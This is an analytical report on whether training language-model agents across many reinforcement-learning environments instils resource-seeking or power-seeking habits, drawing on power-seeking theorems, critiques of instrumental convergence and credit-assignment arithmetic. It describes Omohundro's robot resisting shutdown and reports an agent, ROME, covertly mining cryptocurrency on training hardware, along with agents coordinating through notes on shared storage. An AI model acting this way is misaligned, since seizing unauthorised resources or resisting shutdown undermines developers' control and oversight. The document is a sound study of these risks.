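# Whether instrumental resources carry over across heterogeneous AI training environments

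## What is the question, and how are AI agents trained?

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. Money, energy, information and access, for example, are useful for almost any goal. Much of the worry about AI systems that gather resources or resist shutdown comes from this hypothesis. The original hypothesis concerns agents that reason about how to reach their goals. Another version concerns training and requires no reasoning. If developers train one system on many tasks, and some resource helps with most of them, then training should strengthen whatever behaviour gains that resource. We call this the averaging argument because it is about reward averaged over many tasks. An instrumental resource is anything an agent can gain or keep that raises its chance of success on many different tasks.

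The averaging argument is easiest to accept for a robot trained to run errands in an office building, such as delivering a parcel or checking the boiler. Eight errands in ten lead through a locked door, and a master key hangs on a hook by the entrance. Early in training, the robot moves mostly at random and occasionally picks up the key. Across all errands, attempts with the key succeed more often, so training makes the robot more likely to pick it up. After enough errands, the robot goes to the hook first, and it doesn't need to understand what keys are for to learn this.

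Suppose a language model fixes software bugs, shops on a simulated website and solves mathematics problems. The software comes with files and tests, the shop has a search box and some buttons, and the mathematics problem may be only text. No object appears in all three. While the model works on a proof, the shop does not exist. The things that might play the role of the key here are rather abstract: information, time, tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), permissions, tools and access to computing power.

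Companies now train agents in roughly the second way. Nvidia previously used a separate training stage for each kind of task, but *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on mathematics, coding, search, tool use and other tasks simultaneously. A later Nvidia model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), was trained on a mixture of 21 environments. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek lists 24,667 code tasks, 50,275 search tasks and 1,827 synthetic environments for general tool use in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The software pipeline in *Agent World Model* (2026) generates 1,000 environments, each with its own code and database.

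### Learning by trial and score

All of these use reinforcement learning. An agent in some situation takes an action, observes the result, and continues until the attempt ends and receives a numerical score, called the reward. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the final score. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that actions from high-scoring episodes become more probable and actions from low-scoring episodes become less probable.

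The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action aₜ at step t given the history hₜ of everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward so far. The history matters because the agent seldom sees the whole state of its environment. For example, a model working in a code repository has seen only the files it has opened, and must infer what the others contain or open them too. A language model's actions are mostly text (a line of reasoning, a command, a click written as text), so the history is a growing transcript.

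Developers usually have the model attempt the same task several times (16 times in Nemotron 3 Super's main training stage). The more an attempt outscores the others, the more strongly training reinforces its actions. This margin is called the attempt's advantage.

At the end of an episode, a reset wipes the environment's state, so files return to their original versions and the shopping basket empties. Developers put effort into this because attempts that start from different states are hard to compare. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated Android phone with 20 applications that can be reset to a chosen starting state, and an infrastructure that runs up to 10,000 isolated environments in parallel.

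The robot's building may reset between episodes, just as the language model's environment does. Someone may hang the key back on its hook after every errand. The difference is that the robot's next errand again takes place in a building with a hook, while the language model's next task may take place somewhere with nothing of the kind. Neither agent brings a resource out of an episode. Only the change in the weights survives, and episodes from every environment change the same weights, so if anything carries over, it is a disposition to seek a resource.

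"The same weights" needs a small qualification. Nvidia trained full code repair in a separate stage, after the 21-environment mixture, because those episodes run much longer than the others. For the next model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it trained specialist copies of one network, some for agentic work and others for reasoning, vision or chat, and then trained a single student to match each specialist on that specialist's kind of task. The result is still one network shaped by reward from all the environments, though less directly.

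### What an environment consists of

The field has no settled definition of "environment". Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, use the word to mean the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. They define a task as a prompt plus a grader. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, similarly distinguishes the environment, which determines what an agent can do, from the set of tasks, which determines what it learns to do. Older usage in reinforcement learning counts the reward as part of the environment. That usage suits this report's question better, because two settings with identical tools can reward opposite habits if their scoring differs.

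On this broader reading, a language-model environment has five parts. The prompt states the objective. Tools let the model take actions, such as running a command, querying a search engine or pressing a button. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer that exists for the episode. Limits cap the length of an attempt. In Nemotron 3.5 Super's training, an attempt at a terminal, software or search task could last at most two hours, and in the broader mixture a response could run to 80,000 tokens at first and 128,000 later. A scorer, which may be a program or another model, assigns the reward. The software that supplies the model with its prompt, tools, limits and memory is called the harness.

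Three cases, two of them from Barber and Denain's examples, show how little these parts need have in common:

| | Code repair | Simulated booking site | Mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Fix a fault | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates | Find the answer |
| Actions | Shell commands, file edits | Clicks, typing into fields | Writing text |
| Surroundings | Repository and operating system | Listings, prices, filters | Often none |
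| Scorer | Test suite | Check of the final answer | Comparison with a known answer |

The last column is a limiting case. Barber and Denain note that most mathematics problems need no environment in their sense, because the model uses no tools. But Nvidia trained on its competition problems both with and without a tool for running Python code, so a developer can let the model run code even here.

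Counts of environments can also mislead. A clone of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas coding environments commonly hold one task each because a new repository is easy to set up. A developer with twenty thousand code tasks may therefore have nearly twenty thousand environments, almost all containing a file system, a command line and some tests. These environments resemble each other far more than they resemble a shop environment. The averaging argument depends on how much the environments differ in their states, tools and rules, and their number is a poor measure of that.

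### One episode from start to finish

Suppose a user reports that a calendar library returns the wrong weekday for 29 February. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, the episode begins when the training system launches a container, a packaged file system with the faulty repository already installed. The harness, a modified version of the open-source program OpenHands, opens a terminal session and gives the model the report as its problem statement.

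The model then works in steps, each of which is a shell command or a file operation. It might list the files, open the one that handles dates, write a ten-line script that reproduces the wrong weekday, change a condition, and run the script again. The result of each step is added to the transcript. The model has a fixed maximum number of turns. The harness then extracts the patch (the set of changed lines) and runs the tests that define a correct repair. The reward is 1 if the repair is correct and 0 otherwise. The model's changes, including the ten-line script, are stored in a temporary layer on top of the stored container, and the harness deletes this layer at the end.

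That script is a good example of a modest instrumental resource. It took a step to make, it let the model check whether each later edit had worked, and it would help with most other faults in most other repositories. The reward applies to the whole transcript rather than to the script specifically. But if attempts with such a script pass the tests more often than attempts without one, training will on average make the model more likely to write one.

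Sandboxes are less isolated than this account suggests. Nvidia's containers shared memory and an operating-system kernel with the host machine, so a runaway process in one episode could exhaust the whole machine's memory. A careless "kill all processes" command could even have stopped the training run or the server running the model. Nvidia added a watchdog that kills processes above a memory limit and a filter that blocks such commands. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that has handled millions of sandbox creations, lists responsibility for clearing up after cancelled requests among the demands of operating it. So the environments do share hardware, but developers build them so that an agent should never reach it.

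### Where the idea of instrumental resources comes from

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in the transcript of *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to prevent people from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost any goal, including chess.

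In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He disliked the word "drive" because an agent can pursue something without feeling an urge to, as people do when they file tax returns to avoid trouble. On his account, an agent acts on the instrumental reasons it recognises, and it recognises more of them as it becomes more intelligent.

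Bostrom's argument about resources also depends on the fact that physical resources can be converted into other things. With mature technology, matter and energy can become computers, defences or nearly anything else, so a surplus is useful whatever the goal. Bostrom allowed that an agent without easy ways to acquire or convert resources might find doing so not worth the effort. Separate training environments are an extreme case of this exception, because credit in a simulated shop can't be spent in a code repository at any level of technology.

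Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom argued from training. A short passage in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, comes closer. It says that an agent will not normally see computing power as worth acquiring unless it understands that it is a program and that more computing power helps it do better. It adds that something similar can happen without this understanding, when programmers give the system more computing power, its results improve, and reinforcement strengthens the related policies. But the passage skips a step, because the programmers supply the computing power. Reinforcement can create a habit of *seeking* computing power only if the system's own actions helped to bring about the increase.

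Elsewhere the same entry warns against inferring a drive from a pattern of behaviour. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but they need only want to be somewhere else, not have an urge to buy tickets. The entry makes an exception for learners shaped by reinforcement over a long period. Its example is human curiosity, since people want information whether or not it is useful. A habit left behind by training would be a drive of this kind.

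As of 2016, Arbital held that machine learning was not yet advanced enough for instrumental behaviour to be expected. Experimenters can now look for it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave ten language models tasks in which a shortcut, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, would break an important instruction from the user. The models took such shortcuts relatively rarely over 1,680 runs, and two models accounted for 66.3% of the cases and three tasks for 84.9%. That looks more like a response to particular situations than a general tendency, though a test of finished models cannot show which part of training was responsible. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) comes closer to showing this by measuring successive saved versions of the open model OLMo-3. The rate of instrumental behaviour was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% near step 200, and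 fell to 11.8% by the end, so reinforcement learning did not push it steadily in one direction.

### Three claims

"Training on many tasks makes agents seek resources" runs together claims that can be true or false separately.

1. **Usefulness.** The resource raises the chance of success in many of the training environments.
2. **Reinforcement.** Within those environments, training strengthens the actions that gain the resource.
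3. **Carry-over.** The habit then appears in environments where training did not instil it.

A resource is useful if the robot does better with it than without it, but whether training reinforces pursuing it depends on how attempts that pursued it scored against attempts that did something else. Suppose the developers hand the robot the master key at the start of every errand. The key is as useful as before, but the robot never acts to get it, so training has no key-seeking to strengthen. Or suppose the hook is on the top floor and a porter opens any door on request. Fetching the key still beats standing in front of a locked door, but asking the porter beats fetching the key, so training will favour asking the porter. Arbital makes the same point with air fares. A $20,000 ticket does get the traveller to San Francisco, but that is no reason to expect anyone to buy it when another seller charges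 $400.

Suppose, finally, that the robot has learned to go to the hook, and its owners move it to a building where the doors open with cards from a desk drawer. It may search for whatever opens the doors, or it may equally well go to the bare wall by the entrance, where the hook was in the first building. Its record in the first building would be the same in either case.

Training in one environment can alter behaviour in others. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that large-scale reinforcement learning on code tasks also improved results on other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. By contrast, Nvidia found that training Nemotron 3 Super on a single environment made it severely worse on other benchmarks. But both companies measured scores, not whether the models sought resources. Practising on code can improve a model's mathematics by teaching it to check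 its work, without giving it any tendency to seek permissions or computing power.

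## What does the averaging argument require of the environments?

Whether a resource is useful for "most" tasks depends on which tasks are counted and where they take place. The best-known formal work on this question, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), holds one world fixed and varies the goal. It proves that, in worlds with a certain kind of symmetry, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. This is the theorem most likely to support the averaging argument.

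### Options and power in one fixed world

The argument uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of how a situation changes step by step as an agent acts. It has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay, so an agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy collects more discounted reward. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transitions fixed and treat R as a random draw from some distribution.

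They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the draws:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent did not control. The factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

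Suppose an errand robot comes to a fork with two doors that lock behind it. The left door opens onto a passage with one room, the right door onto a passage with three. The robot must settle in one room for good, and each room's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that n such numbers all fall below x is xⁿ, which makes the average of their maximum n/(n + 1). So the left passage has a POWER of 1/2 and the right passage a POWER of 3/4. If only long-run reward matters, the robot should go right whenever the best of the four rooms is on the right. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so this happens with probability 3/4. (The two figures of 3/4 agree by accident. With two rooms on the left, the right passage would still have a POWER of 3/4, but going right would be optimal with probability 3/5.)

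The theorem does not need uniform rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and the highest number is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues count a claim as true of "most" reward functions when, among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many support it as oppose it. Their symmetry condition is that the options behind the right door contain a copy of the options behind the left one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the robot could do on the left into something it could do on the right. The robot must also have no way into either region except through its door. If both conditions hold, going right is optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate.

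Having more options is not enough if they don't include a copy of the smaller set. Suppose the left door leads for certain to room 1, while the right door offers a choice of two gambles over rooms 2 and 3, at 70:30 or 30:70. Two of the three rooms have a reward of 1 and the third has 0. In two of the three possible arrangements, room 1 has a reward, so going left yields 1 and going right yields at most 0.7 on average. Most arrangements therefore favour the left door, which has fewer options, even though the right door has the higher average across all three arrangements (0.8 against 0.67). Turner and colleagues give an example of the same mismatch between the majority and the average, in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

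Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the two states differ in POWER by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. A far-sighted robot standing beside the hook thus has almost the same POWER whether it is holding the master key or the key is still on the hook. It loses power only by going somewhere from which it can't easily return. Much of what a language model could acquire in a sandbox is, like the key, within easy reach, such as a test script it can write whenever it likes. Turner and colleagues' proofs concern keeping options open and avoiding dead ends such as shutdown, and they only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources.

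### What changes when the worlds are separate

The proof averages over reward functions that all cover the same states, with the same transitions. Moving a reward from a left-hand room to a right-hand room changes what the robot should do because the robot at the fork can reach both. The Pac-Man example has the same structure. The maze and the ghosts stay fixed while the reward varies, and most reward functions favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

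Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for small grids and mazes. In a grid of nine cells, the centre has more POWER than a corner because every cell is within two steps of the centre, while some are four steps from a corner. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has high POWER at every junction, whereas a far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle. Going to the middle is therefore useful for many goals in that maze, but this strategy is no help in a web shop.

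A defender could reply that separate worlds are easy to join. Take the states of the code repository, the shop and the mathematics problem, put them side by side in one huge process, and add a starting state from which chance selects the environment. This is a perfectly legitimate Markov decision process, so the theorem applies to it. But no action in the repository leads to the shop, and rewards in the shop therefore make no difference to the POWER of any state in the repository. The expected reward J of a policy π is only a weighted sum:

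J(π) = p₁J₁(π₁) + p₂J₂(π₂) + … + pₙJₙ(πₙ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of episodes that take place in environment i, Jᵢ is the expected reward there, and πᵢ is the part of the policy that covers that environment's states. The best policy for the sum follows each environment's best policy in that environment's states.

Turner and colleagues' policies can change in one environment without changing in another. Each assigns an action to every state, like a lookup table with one row per state. Suppose a trainable version of such a table starts with a 50% chance of fetching the key in the building and a 50% chance of opening a customer account in the shop. Ten thousand errands in the building might raise the first figure to 99%, but the second would still be 50%, because changing the shop's row has no effect on reward in the building. In an environment the agent has never visited, every row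 would have its starting value. The theorem could therefore hold in every training environment without implying any carry-over. Carry-over requires something that makes a change in one row affect others, and in a language model the obvious candidate is the network's shared parameters.

A shared world does not guarantee averaging either. Suppose the table has separate rows for "at the entrance, with a parcel to deliver" and "at the entrance, with a boiler to check". Errands in the same building then don't influence one another, and the robot learns to fetch the key for the errands that need it. In the example with the gambles, a robot that doesn't know where the rewards are should go right, while a robot that knows should go left two times out of three. Language models usually read their task before they act, so they could learn to get access when the task calls for it, which is much less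 worrying than getting access whenever possible.

Many coding sandboxes, including the repository with the faulty calendar library, hold a single task and so offer no variety of goals to average over. The theorem still applies, since it covers the rearrangements of any single reward function, but nobody trains the model on those rearrangements. Whether training in that repository reinforces keeping options open depends on whether doing so helps repair the fault. A spreadsheet clone with hundreds of tasks is more like the robot's building, but developers choose its tasks for a purpose, and Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements of a reward function are more likely in practice than others.

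Whether thousands of repositories could count as one world with many goals depends on what counts as a state. A modeller could treat every possible history as a separate state, which turns the process into an evenly branching tree where all states have equal POWER. In the essay *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that modellers can't choose the states this way, because the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine them.

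This reply creates a difficulty for language models, since their input really is a history. A model that has found a password has no more possible continuations than one that has not, because a failed login adds text to the transcript just as a successful one does. The password matters only because scorers reward passed tests and correct answers, which are easier to reach with it, rather than arbitrary transcripts. In these environments, the case for convergence depends on what the scorers reward as well as on what the tools allow.

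### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the result does not need optimality, which trained networks rarely achieve. They replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. It applies to procedures that take a setting, such as a reward function, and choose between two sets of outcomes, A and B. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement of the rewards turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then within each family of settings that are rearrangements of one another, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

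At the robot's fork, n is 3 because we can swap the left-hand room's reward with that of any of the three right-hand rooms. This matches the count of 18 to 6. The same reasoning covers agents that accept any outcome above some threshold, and even agents that choose an outcome at random. It does not cover an agent that always goes left regardless of the rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the criterion to reinforcement learning, where the procedure is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. Training is retargetable if rearranging the rewards reliably moves the trained policies from one set of trajectories to another. Their example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a reward for each item the player holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for such games,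 never learns to leave the first room, so no change in the items' values could send it to the sword. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms would stay in the first room if the key were worth more and leave if the two values were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, which would strengthen the tendency to seek power as algorithms improve.

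Turner prefers this result to the earlier one. In the post that introduced it, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner calls the study of optimal policies "a red herring for alignment" and faults the first paper for treating reward as what agents optimise. On Turner's view, reward modifies a network during training and need not become the network's goal. The averaging argument is compatible with that view, because it concerns only which behaviour reward strengthens, but a proof about optimal policies can't establish the argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is similarly cautious. It lists three settings where researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric rewards, learned goals under assumptions about training, and small gridworlds. It leaves open whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

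The retargetability argument does not need an optimal agent, but it still assumes a single environment. Turner and Tadepalli describe the training question as what a policy learns from a given reward function "in a fixed task environment", and the outcomes whose rewards are swapped must all be possible there. Suppose a developer swapped the reward for repairing the calendar library with the reward for booking the cheapest listing. A model working in the repository could not book the listing, so it would have no reward left to earn. Developers often retarget their models by giving them another repository with other tests, but this changes the environment along with the goal, so the counting argument no longer applies.

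### Useful for many goals, pursued by many agents

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

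Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that we can learn little about an agent's behaviour from facts about rearranged versions of its goals. An agent that values being shut down above everything else will shut down, however many rearrangements of its values would make it do otherwise. The number of rearrangements would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, which Thorstad doubts. Someone who helps an old lady across the street did not come close to wanting to rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make it any more likely that they would have wanted to harm her.

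A thought experiment raises the same problem for counting states. Replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering is the better choice under most goals, so designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. A defender might object that any sensible agent would see those states as much alike, but then the number of states was also a poor guide to how agents would treat shutdown.

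Unlike the theorem, the averaging argument doesn't need to appeal to goals that an agent might have had, which puts it in a better position here. The robot actually ran its errands behind locked doors, and those episodes changed its weights. The argument also doesn't count states, so Dreamland would affect training only if developers wrote tasks that reward particular ways of counting sheep. Thorstad remarks that the luck of having one set of values rather than another is hard to assess in Turner and colleagues' model, which includes neither value learning nor training environments. A defender of the averaging argument can respond by describing the training.

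How well the reply works depends on the training tasks. If a sandbox has only one task, the other goals are hypothetical and Thorstad's objection stands. Training could also produce something like Thorstad's reluctance to rob banks, if scorers penalise a model for taking access that its task did not require. A defender of the reply has to show that seeking the resource raised scores in actual training episodes.

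### How much power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence but finds that it often predicts little. Tarsney's agents move through a decision tree towards one of a finite set of outcomes, and their goals are random, with each outcome equally likely to be the favourite. One position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, plus some others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power extends the agent's range of distributions in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position.

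Most real choices are harder to rank, because each option closes off something that the other leaves open. The following example adapts one of Tarsney's proofs to four outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, which makes a good outcome certain instead of 5/6 likely. An agent that cares about only one prize prefers to raise its probability, which gives a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither option therefore gives more power in a sense that would predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose.

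Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do no better, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. We may learn little from it about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from having such power and seeking power requires sacrifices. This might seem to rule out useful predictions about training, where an agent stands to gain only a password or a few more minutes.

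But Tarsney's agents have unknown goals, whereas developers know what tasks they set. If eight in ten tasks require a key, developers can tell that the key is useful without a ranking of power that holds for every conceivable goal. Small resources can also come close to Tarsney's ideal case, in which the agent gains something and gives up nothing. Writing a ten-line test script takes one step and leaves almost every other course of action open. That step matters more when the environment allows fewer steps, so whether the script is worth writing depends on the environment's limits as well as its tasks.

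A model with administrator rights on an isolated computer can put the files into practically any state, so a defender could even argue that near-absolute power is common in training. But the model usually doesn't know which state will pass the tests, and more control over the machine would not provide that knowledge. Its power also covers only the outcomes of that sandbox. Tarsney's comparisons, like Turner and colleagues', concern a single fixed set of outcomes, but complete control of a repository adds no options in the web shop.

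## How long must a resource last to be reinforced?

Most of what an agent gains in a sandbox disappears at the reset. The agent can still learn a habit from gaining such a short-lived resource if doing so changed the score. Whether it does depends on credit assignment, which is how a training algorithm uses one score at the end of an episode to raise or lower the probability of each action in that episode.

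### Eight attempts at one repair

A widely used procedure for language-model agents is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard. GRPO compares each attempt with a group of attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i, with score Rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + δ)

Here R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every action in the attempt receives this same advantage, whether it decided the outcome or only listed some files. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agent environments report only success or failure at the end, so Rᵢ is often 1 or 0. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained software agents this way, with eight attempts per task and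 up to 300 turns per attempt.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at repairing the calendar library. In four of them, it first spends two steps writing a script that reproduces the fault, and three of these attempts pass the tests. In the other four, it starts editing straight away, and one passes. The scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1 (leaving out δ). The attempts with a script average (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5 and the others (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Training will therefore make the model more likely to write a script first.

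This way of assigning credit is crude. One script-writer failed, so its two useful steps are treated as mistakes, while everything the one successful editor did is rewarded. *ProCAP* (2026) lists this among GRPO's limitations in long episodes, where harmful turns get credit if the episode succeeds and useful turns are penalized if it fails. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel, because a step that makes no difference leads to success as often as its alternatives do. With only eight attempts, however, chance can still favor a useless step. If the script were useless and every attempt had a 50% chance of success, the script-writers would still finish two or more successes ahead in about one group in seven.

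The example generalises. Let q be the share of attempts that gain the resource, p₁ the success rate with it and p₀ the success rate without it. The average advantages are then

with the resource: (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)/σ

without the resource: −q(p₁ − p₀)/σ

In the example, q is 1/2, p₁ is 3/4 and p₀ is 1/4. Reinforcement requires that only some attempts in the group gain the resource and that those attempts succeed more often than the rest.

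### When the contrast disappears or reverses

If every sandbox contains the script from the start, the success rate may rise, but it rises for all eight attempts together, and the group has no attempt without the script for comparison. Training can still reinforce using the script but not acquiring it, as with the robot that was handed its master key. Reinforcement also fades once training has instilled the habit of writing the script, because q approaches 1 as more attempts write it, though nothing in the formula then undoes the habit.

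If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. A resource therefore has no effect on training in tasks that the model always solves, or in tasks that it never solves with or without the resource. Moderately difficult tasks have the most influence, and developers select for them. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes Alibaba's agent model ROME, reports that the developers kept about 2,000 such tasks out of some 60,000 candidates.

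Next, suppose the resource is useful only later. In four attempts, while repairing the wrong weekday, the model also compiles a list of the library's other faults, which would speed up future repairs. The list doesn't help with the present tests, so p₁ equals p₀ and the average advantage is zero. If compiling it uses up turns that the repair needed, the advantage is negative. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith defines the episode as "the temporal unit that the training process directly pressures the model to optimize". He warns against confusing a model that wants reward within the episode with one that wants reward over all time, since training directly pressures the model only towards the former.

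*Let It Flow* reports that during reinforcement learning, ROME at times diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining, which its tasks neither requested nor required. Mined coins don't help pass a test in the same sandbox, so task scores alone would not have steadily reinforced the mining. The developers matched suspicious network traffic to particular episodes, but this doesn't show that those episodes scored higher. Chance could have reinforced the mining for a while, if episodes with mining happened to score above others in their group, or the mining could have grown out of a habit with some other origin.

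Finally, gaining the resource may take too many turns. Suppose the harness allows ten turns and a typical repair takes nine. Spending two turns on a script now makes most script-writers run out of turns, so one of the four succeeds, compared with three of the others. The averages swap signs, and training discourages the script even though it is as informative as before.

Two turns of preparation take up a much larger share of an episode in some environments than in others. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives typical episode lengths of 5 to 20 turns for simulated households and shops, and 20 to more than 100 for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Two turns are 10% to 40% of an episode in a simulated household or shop and at most 10% of one in SWE-bench. Training could therefore reinforce preparation in one environment and discourage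 it in another, even if the resource is equally useful in both.

### Where resources sit and when they disappear

Each candidate for an instrumental resource has a location, and the location largely determines how long the resource lasts:

| Resource | Location | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Information the model has read | The context, meaning the text the model can still see | At the end of the episode, or earlier if the harness shortens the transcript |
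| Scripts, installed tools, downloaded data | Files in the sandbox | When the sandbox resets or closes |
| Granted access | Settings in the sandbox, or an account on an outside server | Settings go at the reset. An outside account may survive, but the password leaves with the context |
| Remaining turns, tokens or time | A counter in the harness | When the attempt ends. The next attempt starts with a full allowance |
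| Notes and files on shared storage | A server that several sandboxes can reach | When someone clears the server |

The software that manages ROME's sandboxes, for example, gives each task its own sandbox and lets the training system create an environment, reset it to its default state, advance it by one step, and close it. It can also save a sandbox's current state as a new image. If a developer did this after an agent had installed a debugger, the debugger would survive later resets. But every new episode would start with it, so there would be no reason for training to reinforce installing it.

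For a final score to reinforce a resource, the agent must at least gain the resource, use it, and have the result scored before the reset. The resource doesn't have to last until the end of the episode, so a password that expires after one login is enough if that login helps to pass the tests. If the agent doesn't use a cloud account until after the reset, the score can't reinforce it, even if the account lasts for years.

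In GRPO, the delay between gaining a resource and using it makes no difference within an episode, because every step receives the same advantage. (In the version that Kang and colleagues use, each episode's weight is spread over its tokens, so a single step counts for less in a longer episode.) ROME's training algorithm does account for delay. It divides an episode into chunks, most of which end in a tool call, and multiplies the final reward by γ once for each chunk remaining. With γ at 0.95, a chunk 40 places before the end would receive about 13% of the credit that the last chunk receives. Agents usually prepare early, so this discounting weakens the reinforcement of preparation most in the longest episodes.

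ROME's developers also started some attempts partway through a successful example, first near its end and then from progressively earlier points. If the example includes a step that gains access, every attempt that starts after this step already has access. Some attempts can gain access and others fail to only when the starting point is before that step. But the algorithm also trains the model to imitate the example's earlier steps directly, so the model can learn to gain a resource by copying, without a comparison between the scores of attempts that gain it and attempts that don't.

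### Who benefits when something outlasts the reset

Suppose that many sandboxes can reach one server, and that an agent repairing the calendar library leaves a note there about which line to change. The note survives the reset. An hour later, another agent finds the note and passes its tests because of it. Training then reinforces that agent's steps of looking on the server, reading the note and following the advice. But GRPO adjusts the probability of the writer's actions according to the writer's own advantage, which depends on the writer's patch. The writer therefore gets no reward for leaving the note, which used a turn.

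Within a group, a helpful note even lowers its writer's advantage. If the writer is one of four successes in a group of eight, its advantage is +1. If its note then turns another attempt from a failure into a success, the group's mean rises to 0.625 and the writer's advantage falls to about +0.77. If the writer had failed, its advantage would have fallen from −1 to about −1.29. When the attempt that finds the note is working on a different task, its success doesn't affect the writer's advantage.

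Asking a question is different, because an answer can help the agent that asked. This only works if another agent checks the server and replies while the first still has turns left. An answer that arrives after the first agent has submitted its patch doesn't help that agent, though later visitors can use both the question and the answer right away. The agent that replies uses a turn and gains only if something useful comes back before its own episode ends. Long episodes and many parallel sandboxes make timely answers more likely.

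An agent may also write for its own later use, for example to keep a result that the harness is about to drop from its context. Training can reinforce this in the ordinary way. Other agents may then find what it wrote. In training runs that OpenAI reviewed, notes written as external memory led other agents to try collaborating.

Scoring each episode separately therefore favours searching shared places, using whatever is there, and asking for help where answers come quickly. It doesn't favour leaving useful things for others, so the supply of notes depends on by-products of private use, exchanges that benefit both sides before their episodes end, or habits that arose for other reasons. A finder needs no cooperative motive or interest in the future, because the note is information it can find and use to improve its score within one episode.

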